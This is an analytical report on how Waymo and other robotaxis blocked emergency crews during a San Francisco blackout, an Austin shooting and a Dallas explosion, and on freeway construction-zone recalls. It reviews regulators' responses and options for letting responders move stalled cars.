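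Marking a blackout region can work better than hiring because it reduces the number of requests. In the example above, if 15 requests a minute came in, the company would need either 30 workers instead of 20 or a third fewer requests. But the marking only helps with power failures. An earthquake or a large evacuation could leave many cars needing help at once for other reasons, and the company would then depend on its alarm and extra staff. Cooper could not say how many people Waymo had added to handle surges. The company also declined to tell the supervisors how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

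The city's emergency management and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect their geofence notices directly to its software. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Both sides agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to move stalled cars, a role that Carroll called "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone and that, even when they get through, its remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

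Waymo has called the blackout "a novel challenge" and told the CPUC that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. Missy Cummings, head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying "This is not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, another specialist in automated-vehicle safety, suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites, with city officials invited. The city asked the CPUC for similar measures: emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars had stopped.

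The city worried most about what a larger fleet would do in a larger disaster, and the queue example suggests that the concern was reasonable. If Waymo doubled its fleet without adding remote staff, a surge that the staff could once have handled could overwhelm them. State regulators have taken up only part of the problem. According to CPUC (2026), an August letter about a Waymo application, commission staff had asked the company for more information, and it responded in May with its procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions. Those procedures do not address blocked ambulances.

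### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey began his inquiry into remote assistance on February 3, 2026, with letters to the seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) sets out the findings. Only Waymo said how many remote workers it had on duty. The table shows what the companies disclosed about where their remote workers are based, which driver's licences they hold, and the one-way data delay between them and the car.

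| Company | Location of remote staff | Driver's licence | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not given |
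| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Philippine licence for the overseas half | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 |

Markey's report is most critical of Waymo's overseas staff, who make up about half its remote workforce. It argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test and that distance adds delay. Waymo replied that it trains these workers on local road rules, retrains them every six months, and reserves the most complex tasks, including dealing with police, for a team based in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters little when staff are giving a stationary car a yes-or-no answer, though it would matter a great deal if they were steering. It cannot explain why an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

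Markey had asked Waymo for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and a person beginning to deal with it. Two months after the blackout, Waymo replied that the average time to get an answer was "a matter of seconds", but it gave no worst case. An average over millions of miles of ordinary driving hides the hours when the system fails, which are the ones that matter to emergency crews. Waymo also withheld its staffing policies, including the ratio of workers to vehicles, as confidential business information, although a rough ratio can be calculated from the totals it has published.

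All seven companies said that their software would reject unsafe advice from remote staff. Markey's report questions this, citing a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's checks did not catch that mistake, so letting cars act on faster, less careful approvals during a surge would also be risky.

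The letters also show that companies prepare differently for overloaded remote staff or a car that will not move. Zoox wrote that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer robotaxis into service or bring in more staff if necessary, which limits the backlog of requests. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull safely off the freeway if no remote worker answers. Waymo wrote that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but in the blackout many cars still had a connection and were waiting for remote staff to respond.

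Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, partly so that nobody has to wait for a first responder to move it. Markey's report raises concerns about this practice and calls for Tesla to disclose how often its staff intervene. However, low-speed remote driving could help ambulance crews by clearing a car that its software fails to move. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a car at 2 miles an hour from the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

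### The stalled cars of July 4, 2026

Waymo cars stopped in large numbers again on July 4, 2026, after a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that dozens stalled in traffic and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal quoted a social media post in which a spectator, Damian Hernandez, described being trapped behind stalled Waymos for more than four hours.

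Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some batteries (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). That is plausible, since a robotaxi stuck in traffic still has to power its sensors and computers. The crowd would have caused severe delays even without robotaxis. Streetsblog SF's *Lack of good transit is the real culprit* (2026) estimated that more than 100,000 people had gone to a part of the waterfront with no rail service and few high-capacity buses. The city's transport agency logged 41,000 more boardings than on the previous Fourth of July. Local News Matters reported that 30-minute shuttle rides took about an hour and a half.

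Lurie nevertheless linked the two events in a letter to the state's transportation secretary. He wrote that Waymo's cars had struggled even before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they had blocked key streets and Muni shuttles were trapped in the gridlock. He wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars could handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches.

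As in the blackout, many cars met the same unusual conditions at the same time, stopped together, and could not clear the road without help. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". There is no good evidence that the queue for remote assistance was again the bottleneck. The traffic signals were working, and a remote worker's approval cannot recharge a battery or open a gap in a traffic jam. Press accounts from July contain no waiting times for Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's changes after the blackout were mostly meant to address dark signals and slow remote assistance, so they would have done little for a car boxed in by a crowd.

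## Austin and Dallas, 2026: blocked crews at a mass shooting and a gas explosion

In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars blocked streets during a mass shooting in Austin and a gas explosion in Dallas. Responders reached Waymo's staff much sooner than in the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers waited on hold for someone who could move a stalled car. But in each city, an officer still had to get into the driver's seat to clear a street.

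### Nueces Street

Shortly before 2 a.m. on Sunday, March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin's nightlife district. He killed three people and wounded 15 before police shot and killed him. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m., according to the Austin Chronicle's report on a city council hearing in April. FOX 7 Austin's earlier report, *Austin 6th Street shooting*, put the call at about 1:40. Police and paramedics reached the bar within 57 seconds.

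About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo with no passenger stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, a block and a half from the bar. Waymo told FOX 7 that a rider had hailed the car after the shooting, and that it detected a blocked road near the pickup point and began a U-turn. An ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded", which left it sideways in the street.

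A bystander filmed nearly two minutes of the standoff, which Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car with a phone, which is how Waymo teaches responders to contact its specialists. Someone on the video tells the operator about an active shooter, and Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, identifies the speaker as the officer. After another 30 seconds the officer got in. It then took almost a minute, with Waymo's staff on the line, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance turned around and took another route.

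Estimates of the delay range from about a minute to "a few minutes", partly because people measured from different starting points. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The Texas Tribune timed the officer's part at a minute and a half, which is consistent with the steps shown in the video.

Yielding to an ambulance is normally right, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks the whole street. Most human drivers would have finished the turn or pulled up over the kerb. Koopman, the automated-vehicle safety specialist who had suggested disaster drills after the blackout, told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", which is where machine learning does worst. That describes the failure reasonably well but doesn't identify which part of the software caused it. Waymo gave its detailed account of the event to officials in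 confidence.

### The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe

Within minutes, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Four or five Waymos were stopped at the corner of Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the Austin Fire Department, told the April hearing that firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars south. The cars stayed put through several cycles of the traffic light and moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

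Because the light was changing, the cars must have had a green at some point while officers were also waving them through, so a red light can't be the whole explanation. The cars may have stopped because of the emergency lights behind them, as several had in San Francisco in 2023, or because of pedestrians. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reports that officials at the hearing played a video of another Waymo that had frozen among people on foot. Whatever the cause, the officers' signals did not get the cars moving again. William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told the same hearing that the city had noticed driverless cars struggling with human traffic control since July 2023. Claims Journal reported that one of the two recalls Waymo announced in November 2026 concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

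Waymo's public statements described the car on Nueces Street and the company's efforts to keep other cars away, but did not address Holmes's account of Guadalupe. Waymo also did not attend the April 29 hearing, a joint meeting of the council's public safety and mobility committees. Five council members had invited the company in an open letter on March 11, according to a notice to colleagues from one of them, Zohaib "Zo" Qadri (*April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

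Waymo said it had already answered every question in private briefings with more than 15 city officials. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management there, argued in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a public forum was "probably not the most effective way" to get into the details. That may be true of the engineering, but without one, nobody could question the company in public about why several of its cars had failed to respond to firefighters for several minutes.

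Holmes also complained that Waymo had not accepted his department's offer to set up hose lines and intersections and run through hand signals with its cars. Waymo replied that it regularly updates its emergency procedures with feedback from local partners. Before the hearing, Qadri said the council had no verbal or written commitment from Waymo to adopt the measures city staff had proposed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*.

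### The exclusion zone

Austin already had a system meant to keep robotaxis away from scenes like this. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a set of slides for a city commission, the dispatch system automatically emails the companies about an emergency, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour.

The city said the March 1 zone was late and too small. Paige Ellis, who chairs the mobility committee, told FOX 7 Austin that the zone came about half an hour after the dispatchers' notice. Roger Patterson, an ambulance service commander, told the hearing that it was "significantly smaller" than the city expected. A zone with a 500-foot radius covers a quarter of the area of one with a 1,000-foot radius.

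Waymo said that it placed its first zones as soon as it heard from the city and enlarged them when the city clarified how serious the incident was. Both accounts could be partly right if Waymo drew a small zone quickly but reached the size the city wanted only half an hour later. The time stamps on the city's email and on each version of the zone would show whether that happened.

If Ellis's figure is right and the email went out with the first 911 call, the zone took effect at about 2:30 a.m., more than 20 minutes after the car stopped on Nueces Street. Even a fast response would have had to come within eight minutes to prevent that blockage. The rider may also have requested the car before the zone existed, since people fleeing a shooting need a way home and hail whatever is nearby. An exclusion zone makes them walk farther for a ride, which is a small inconvenience if it keeps the streets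 clear. It has less effect on cars already inside, which need a separate instruction, such as to leave by a particular street or to park.

Waymo has since enlarged its exclusion zones and told FOX 7 that, for significant events, they now match or exceed what the city requests.

### Whether the delay mattered

The blockage on Nueces Street probably did not harm patients. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), Christa Stedman, a spokeswoman for the Austin-Travis County ambulance service, said the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but did not significantly affect patient care. The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said that more than 20 of its units had responded and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. The ambulance had other streets to use, and the officer knew the procedure for moving the car.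 Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the transport safety group Farm & City, told the Texas Tribune that police had no such procedure four years earlier.

Several of these reassurances cover less than they seem to. The 57 seconds measure how quickly the first responders arrived, several minutes before the car blocked Nueces Street, not whether ambulances that came later for the wounded were delayed. Luckritz made his comments on March 2, when public attention was on the car in the video. At the April hearing, city officials again said that the Nueces blockage had not affected patient care, but the Chronicle reports no similar assurance about Guadalupe. More cars stood in the way there, several ambulances were waiting, and hand signals alone took up several minutes. No official has reported that the Guadalupe blockage harmed a patient, but there is much less public evidence about it than about the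 one on Nueces Street.

The ambulance's detour also depended on where the car stopped. Central Austin is a grid, so a crew can usually go around the block. If the car had stopped on a dead-end street, or between parked cars on a narrow one, the ambulance would have had to wait until the officer had dealt with the car.

The cars also took up the time of the people who had to deal with them. The five council members called it unacceptable that emergency personnel had to leave their vehicles to move a robotaxi during an active response. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, went further, telling Axios that a system that can't handle lights and sirens in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves it can. Suspension would be a severe response to a three-minute delay that isn't known to have harmed anyone. It is easier to defend as a response to Guadalupe, where the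 failure involved several cars and lasted longer.

### The explosion in Dallas

The Dallas explosion happened on Thursday, May 28, 2026. A Witherite Law Group press release wrongly gives the year as 2025, since Waymo didn't open its Dallas service to riders until February 2026. May 28 was also the date Texas had set for driverless car companies to start registering with the state.

Someone reported a gas leak at The Clyde, a 22-unit apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighborhood of Dallas, and firefighters arrived within two minutes. They had finished their standard preparations and were about to enter when the apartment exploded, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026). The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *‘Enormous’ explosion kills three, including a child, at Oak Cliff apartments* (2026) gives the time as about 12:47 p.m. The explosion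 killed three people, including a mother and her 18-month-old son, and sent five others to the hospital. More than 100 firefighters eventually fought the blaze, so a blocked street could delay reinforcements even though the first crew was already there.

Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable with Dallas County, was one of the first officers to respond. On his way he found an empty Waymo sitting sideways in the street. His body camera recorded what followed, and the footage became public a week later:

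1. Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached inside to grab the steering wheel.
2. He pressed the car's button for rider support, and an assistant answered through the speakers. Banda explained that there was a fire around the corner and that the car had to move.
3. The assistant replied "One second". More than 30 seconds later, the assistant told him that the system seemed to be having a minor issue.
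4. Banda offered to move the car himself. The assistant said that he would first need Banda's agency and badge number.
5. Banda protested ("Come on, man, we need you to move it"), got in once the assistant had unlocked the car, and drove it out of the way.

The whole exchange took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo disputes that the car was blocking the street. It said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other drivers were doing, and had paused for passing traffic when the officer walked up. It also said other vehicles got past without difficulty while he dealt with the car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the fire trucks' route as "partially" blocked. Other vehicles could have got past even so, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.

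The footage does not establish that a fire crew waited for three and a half minutes. Banda told reporters that he could hear sirens coming and that an engine carrying hoses was driving down the street when Waymo released the car, so he seems to have cleared the way just in time. He also described a bigger obstacle in FOX 4's *Dallas apartment explosion*, saying that workers from the gas company, Atmos, were struggling to find a shutoff valve and that firefighters "couldn't do much until they shut it off". The Waymo therefore probably made little or no difference to the victims, but if Banda had arrived two minutes later, the engine might have reached the car before he could move it.

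In both cities, the car was turning around to get away from an emergency when it stopped sideways across the street to yield to someone else. A rule requiring the car to finish its turn whenever the path was clear might have prevented both blockages. It would help less in a crowd, where the car may never detect a clear path.

### Proving that a caller is a responder

The assistant in Dallas had a reason to ask who Banda was. According to The Autopian's *A Waymo Robotaxi Blocked An Ambulance During An Active Shooter Incident*, a person generally needs permission from Waymo's remote staff before driving one of its cars. If staff gave permission to anyone who claimed to be a police officer, an impostor could steal a car or drive away with a passenger in the back.

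But the assistant's request for a badge number could do little to stop an impostor, because officers wear their badges in plain view. Unless somebody phones the agency to confirm it, the number is only a record of who claimed to have taken the car. That record helps in a later dispute about damage, but Waymo could collect it after the street was clear. The car's cameras could have given the assistant better evidence on the spot, such as a uniform or a patrol car with its lights on.

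How Banda reached Waymo may also have made a difference. The officer in Austin scanned a code meant for responders, while Banda used the passenger button. Staff who answer a passenger line have more reason to doubt a caller who asks for the controls. In March, Dallas officials told the Texas Tribune that they were still working out how to deal with driverless cars, while San Antonio's police and fire departments already had training and a quick-reference guide. If Dallas County's constables had no such guide by late May, that could explain part of the difference between a minute and a half in Austin and three and a half minutes in Dallas. Banda spent little of that time on the identity question and more on trying to get the car to respond and then waiting for the assistant.

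Even a short check adds up over many calls. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask to drive a robotaxi away is an impostor, that a check takes 20 seconds, and that it catches half of the impostors. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The company would have to check 2,000 callers to stop one impostor, and the callers, nearly all of them genuine responders, would wait a total of about 11 hours. If the check caught only one impostor in ten, the wait would be about 55 hours. The delay matters little when an officer wants a car at the kerb moved out of a parade route, but 20 seconds can matter when an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

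So the identity check should depend on what the caller wants. A request that the car drive forward ten feet needs hardly any proof of identity, because the software still drives and avoids collisions. Letting the caller take the wheel carries more risk. Waymo's assistant did roughly this in Dallas, trying to solve the problem remotely before asking for the badge number, but the remote attempt failed and the check began only afterwards. Staff could ask for identification while they wait for the system, so that the officer doesn't have to wait again for the check.

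### Codes, dispatch links and manual override

There are several ways to make the check faster, and each creates a different opportunity for abuse or error.

A code is the simplest way to verify a responder's identity. The QR code on a Waymo connects a responder to the right people, but it doesn't verify who scanned it, since anyone nearby can do so. A secret code that police and fire departments issued to their staff and changed regularly would be real evidence of identity, and would take only seconds to read out. But it would be hard to keep the code secret among thousands of people in dozens of agencies, and to make sure each of them had the current one during an emergency. A leaked code could be worse than none, because the robotaxi company's staff would trust whoever used it. If every company had its own code, responders would also have to work out which one applied. Scanning or typing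 a code also requires a device, which is a problem for crews that don't carry phones.

An automatic link to the dispatch center could give the company the location of an emergency and the crews sent there before anyone calls. Its staff could then accept a request from a uniformed person at the scene without asking for a badge number, and could instruct nearby cars to leave. Austin's automatic email is a basic form of this link. Its main weakness, as the night of the shooting showed, is that it helps only once the company acts on it.

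The link would also have to include every agency that might respond. Banda worked for a county constable, so a feed from the city's fire dispatchers might not have listed him. The link would be a security risk too, because someone who broke into it or forged its messages could clear robotaxis from a whole district or persuade staff to release cars to the wrong people. Companies could limit the damage by using dispatch messages to speed up unlocking decisions but not to automate them.

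With a manual override, a responder could take control of the car on the spot with a key, card or switch, without making a phone call. San Francisco's fire department requested this in 2023. It is also the only one of the three methods that could work without a network connection. Stanford CIS pointed out after the blackout that Waymo's cars could not have received remote help if wireless communications had failed along with the power.

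The risk is that a key that opens every car in a fleet will eventually be lost, stolen or copied. A company could make a stolen key less useful by capping the car's speed at a walking pace, recording who uses the key, and letting remote staff stop the car. A car that can only crawl a few hundred feet is of little use to a thief but can still get out of an ambulance's way. Staff could check the responder's identity afterwards, because a mistake is easier to correct than a delay. An impostor could still endanger a passenger, so the company might limit the unchecked override to empty cars, like those in the Nueces Street and Dallas videos.

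Giving crews manual control is harder in a vehicle with no steering wheel. When Zoox began testing its pods in Austin, the city's fire department told the company that "we need to have control of that product" to get it off the road, Axios reported. The department was still waiting to see how Zoox would provide that control. A handheld controller is one possibility, but crews would need to carry it or find it in the vehicle.

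A person who takes the wheel can move only one car at a time. At Sixth and Guadalupe, clearing four or five Waymos by hand would have taken four or five officers away from the shooting, or required one officer to make several trips. It would have been far better for Waymo to move the whole line with one instruction, provided its staff could trust the first firefighter who asked.

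## Driving into crime scenes, fires and closed roads

In Austin and Dallas, Waymo cars stopped across streets that emergency crews needed. Driverless cars have also driven into areas that police, firefighters or road workers had closed. This endangers people inside the closed area, who are usually on foot and may not be watching for traffic.

### How a closure reaches the car

A robotaxi can get information about a closure in advance from its map or on the spot from its sensors. The map stores detailed locations of lanes, kerbs and signals, and company staff can mark a lane or ramp as closed so that the routing software avoids it. This works best for road construction, which crews usually schedule in advance. Police and firefighters close streets without warning, so the map changes only after someone sends a geofence notice or another car in the fleet encounters the obstruction. California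 now backs such notices with penalties, under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Even a scheduled closure may not follow its schedule, because crews start late, finish early or move to the next lane during the night. Fox News pointed out that the car then has to adjust to a road that no longer matches its map, and that a familiar ramp that is suddenly blocked can confuse human drivers too.

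Software can detect a traffic cone fairly easily, but what the cone means depends on the others around it. One cone may mark a pothole or have fallen off a truck, while fifty in a slanting line mean that a lane is ending. The federal manual on traffic control devices recommends spacing cones no more than one foot apart for each mile an hour of the speed limit where a lane tapers to a close, and no more than twice that along the closed stretch. On a 65-mile-an-hour freeway, the gaps can be 65 feet in the taper and 130 feet after it. The longer gap is more than eight times the length of a Waymo Jaguar. Software that checked only for objects in its path would treat those gaps as open road, so the car also has to infer the line that the cones form, even after a passing truck has knocked some over.

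Police tape is harder to detect because it is only about three inches wide. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart (an illustrative figure), they are about six inches apart at 150 feet and can miss the tape. They will reliably hit it only within about 70 feet, a distance the car covers in about two seconds at 25 miles an hour. Cameras can detect tape from farther away, but it sags and twists, and a strip left hanging from a lamp post looks much like one that still closes the street. Flares are bright but small, and in camera images they can look like tail lights or reflections.

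A parked fire engine is easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether traffic can pass it. The crew may be inside a building while traffic passes normally, or they may have parked the engine across the road as a barrier. Human drivers usually tell which from the people around the engine.

Lidar pulses bounce off smoke particles, so a thick cloud can register as a solid object, and cameras lose contrast. Radar mostly passes through smoke but gives a coarser picture. Engineers can make the software ignore clouds so that cars don't stop for steam from manholes, but a car may then drive into smoke that has firefighters in it.

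The same trade-off applies to the other markers. A car that treated every cone as a road closure would keep stopping for cones that crews forgot to collect, and might block an ambulance.

### Crime scenes and fires

In February 2026, a Waymo drove into a crime scene in Atlanta. Police often mark crime scenes with little more than tape and a patrol car, and inside there may be shell casings on the road, injured people, or officers looking for a gunman. Even at walking speed, a car can destroy evidence or distract an officer at a dangerous moment. In 2023, two Cruise cars had entered a taped-off part of Clay Street in San Francisco.

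An empty Zoox pod drove into a fire scene on June 20, 2026, according to Live in the Future's *NHTSA Gave Robotaxi Companies 23 Days to Fix Emergency Interference*. The site publishes articles written by AI models, so its account deserves some caution. The pod reportedly braked hard in an area where smoke had reduced visibility, and a remote operator guided it out. On July 7, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles and acknowledged that its perception system could not reliably detect smoke.

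If that account is right, the pod reacted to the smoke too late and then had to stop inside the scene. Because the pod had no steering wheel, firefighters had to rely on the remote operator, who did better than the remote staff in many of the San Francisco cases. Live in the Future also reports that this was Zoox's fourth recall since late 2024, after problems with lane crossings, pedestrian detection and hard braking. It concludes that the variety of failures suggests an immature system, though a company that files recalls readily would have a similar list.

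The evidence about freeway closures is much better, because Waymo had to describe them in defect reports to NHTSA. The cars' task is similar, since they must recognize a temporary boundary that people have set up and stay outside it.

### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. A spokesperson said the company had been driving on California highways for years before that (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

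Waymo's report for recall 26E035, published by NHTSA, says its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times that spring. One car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. The closures were planned in advance, but the cars' sensors and software did not recognize the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures.

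Four weeks later, on May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car had trouble where "the lanes were kind of all merging" (Washington Times, 2026). "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," Slade says in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car.

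Waymo blamed misplaced priorities, a failure to recognize the zone, or both. Slade's account fits the first explanation, because merging brings other vehicles close and the car could have entered the coned-off lane to avoid them.

A simplified example shows how the two causes can combine. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a set of penalties and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose that staying in the open lane beside a merging truck carries a penalty of 8. Moving across the cones carries a penalty of 1, plus *W* × *p*, where *W* is the penalty for entering a closed lane and *p* is the probability, as the software estimates it, that the lane really is closed. The car crosses the cones whenever 1 + *W* × *p* is less than 8. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated.)

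| Penalty for entering a closed lane (*W*) | The car crosses the cones if its estimate of *p* is |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anything, even 100% |
| 10 | Below 70% |
| 20 | Below 35% |
| 70 | Below 10% |

With a penalty of 5, the car enters the lane even when the software assigns a 100% probability to the closure, so the error comes entirely from the software's priorities. With a penalty of 10, the car enters only if the software has partly failed to recognize the closure.

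Raising the penalty as far as possible would cause other problems. At 70, a suspicion of just over 10 percent would keep the car out of a lane, so a few stray cones could leave it stuck. The car would also stay beside a truck that was about to hit it, even though a human driver might reasonably swerve through the cones into an empty lane.

### Recall 26E035 and the June fix

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area entries. On June 8, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "identified an area of improvement".

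The report Waymo submitted on June 17 described the remedy only in general terms, but an amended version dated July 2 gives the details. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones, a change that may be connected to the police pursuit in May. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had entered one.

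The update began on June 16 and reached every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

Most of these safeguards depend on the car detecting the construction zone. If it misses the cones, it will not slow down for them or give them more weight. The main exception is advance information about closures, which works only if it is accurate. As Waymo describes it, the better response to emergency vehicles also applies only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

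### New entries in October and the roadblock on Interstate 280

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the company's second recall report, 26E086. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more cars then drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. Rivers dates those three entries to November 9 and adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11 entries.

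At about the same time, a Waymo tried to get past a moving roadblock that the California Highway Patrol was running on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris from the northbound side. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the Waymo reaching the stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to close the gap, and it went back to waiting with the other cars.

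Nobody was hurt, and the Waymo eventually stayed behind the patrol cars. But officers can be on foot in the lanes ahead while debris is cleared, so a car that gets through the line may reach them at speed. The June fix would probably not have helped even if it had worked perfectly, because its improved response to emergency vehicles was triggered by detecting a construction zone, and there was none.

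Accounts of the dates conflict, which makes it harder to judge the November 6 update. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the Associated Press quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Potter places the cars near Burlingame and dates the traffic break to November 6. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that someone filmed the traffic break on Tuesday, November 10, a day after the three entries in the recall report.

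There may have been two groups of three cars, with the November 5 group among the earlier eight. It seems at least as likely that there was one group and one version has the wrong date, since both put the freeway entries a day before the traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, says both incidents happened "last week", which fits the later dates. If all the entries happened by November 5, they are not evidence against the November 6 update. The October entries are evidence against the June fix whichever dates are right.

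### California's ban and recall 26E086

The DMV's freeway ban took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) presents the roadblock video as the reason for the ban. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman put more weight on the construction zones, telling KQED that the hazard came from "recurring incursions" into places where people were working and that the Interstate 280 incident had also contributed. He said the new incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 entries.

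Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is difficult to accept because Waymo itself had reported 13 entries in two metropolitan areas in the spring, and 11 in the autumn, after it had told NHTSA about a remedy. Its point that the Route 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries is more persuasive, though a car in a work zone can miss people by luck.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards, and has given no timeline. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. KQED describes the order as covering testing too, but the DMV's stated finding is about driverless operation, so the order may not cover tests with a person at the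 wheel.

Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", it told Paoletto. It then filed recall 26E086 alongside a separate recall over officers' hand signals. It had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

### Why the fix did not hold

The federal recall system was designed mainly for faulty parts. Replacing a bad airbag inflator removes the defect from that car, so the share of cars repaired is a good measure of a recall's success. In the June recall, Waymo installed new software on every affected car within two weeks, but that does not show whether the software fixed the problem. Waymo's amended report describes what the software does but gives no test results.

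Tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets, and that the company tests the new software at 300 closures. The chance that the company sees no failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If the fleet then meets 200 closures a night, it will make about seven wrong entries in 37 days, close to the eight that Waymo reported for the 37 days from October 1. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. For a failure rate *p*, the number needed is about 3 ÷ *p*.

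Simulation can quickly generate thousands of road closures, but only the kinds that engineers have recorded or thought to create. The I-280 traffic break shows that police can close a road in ways nobody included in the tests.

The June fix may still have reduced the number of entries. There were 13 over 38 days in the spring and eight over 37 days in the autumn, when the fleet was larger. But 12 of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, which suggests that several cars drove into the same closure, or into a few close together. The total therefore depends heavily on which closures the cars happened to meet. To judge the fix, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly in each period.

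Another possible explanation is that Waymo changed the system after repairing it. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of its automated driving system (ADS), while the November recall also covers the sixth. A repair that works on one generation may not work on another with different sensors. But this can't explain all the new entries, because Wilkins reports that cars of both generations were involved.

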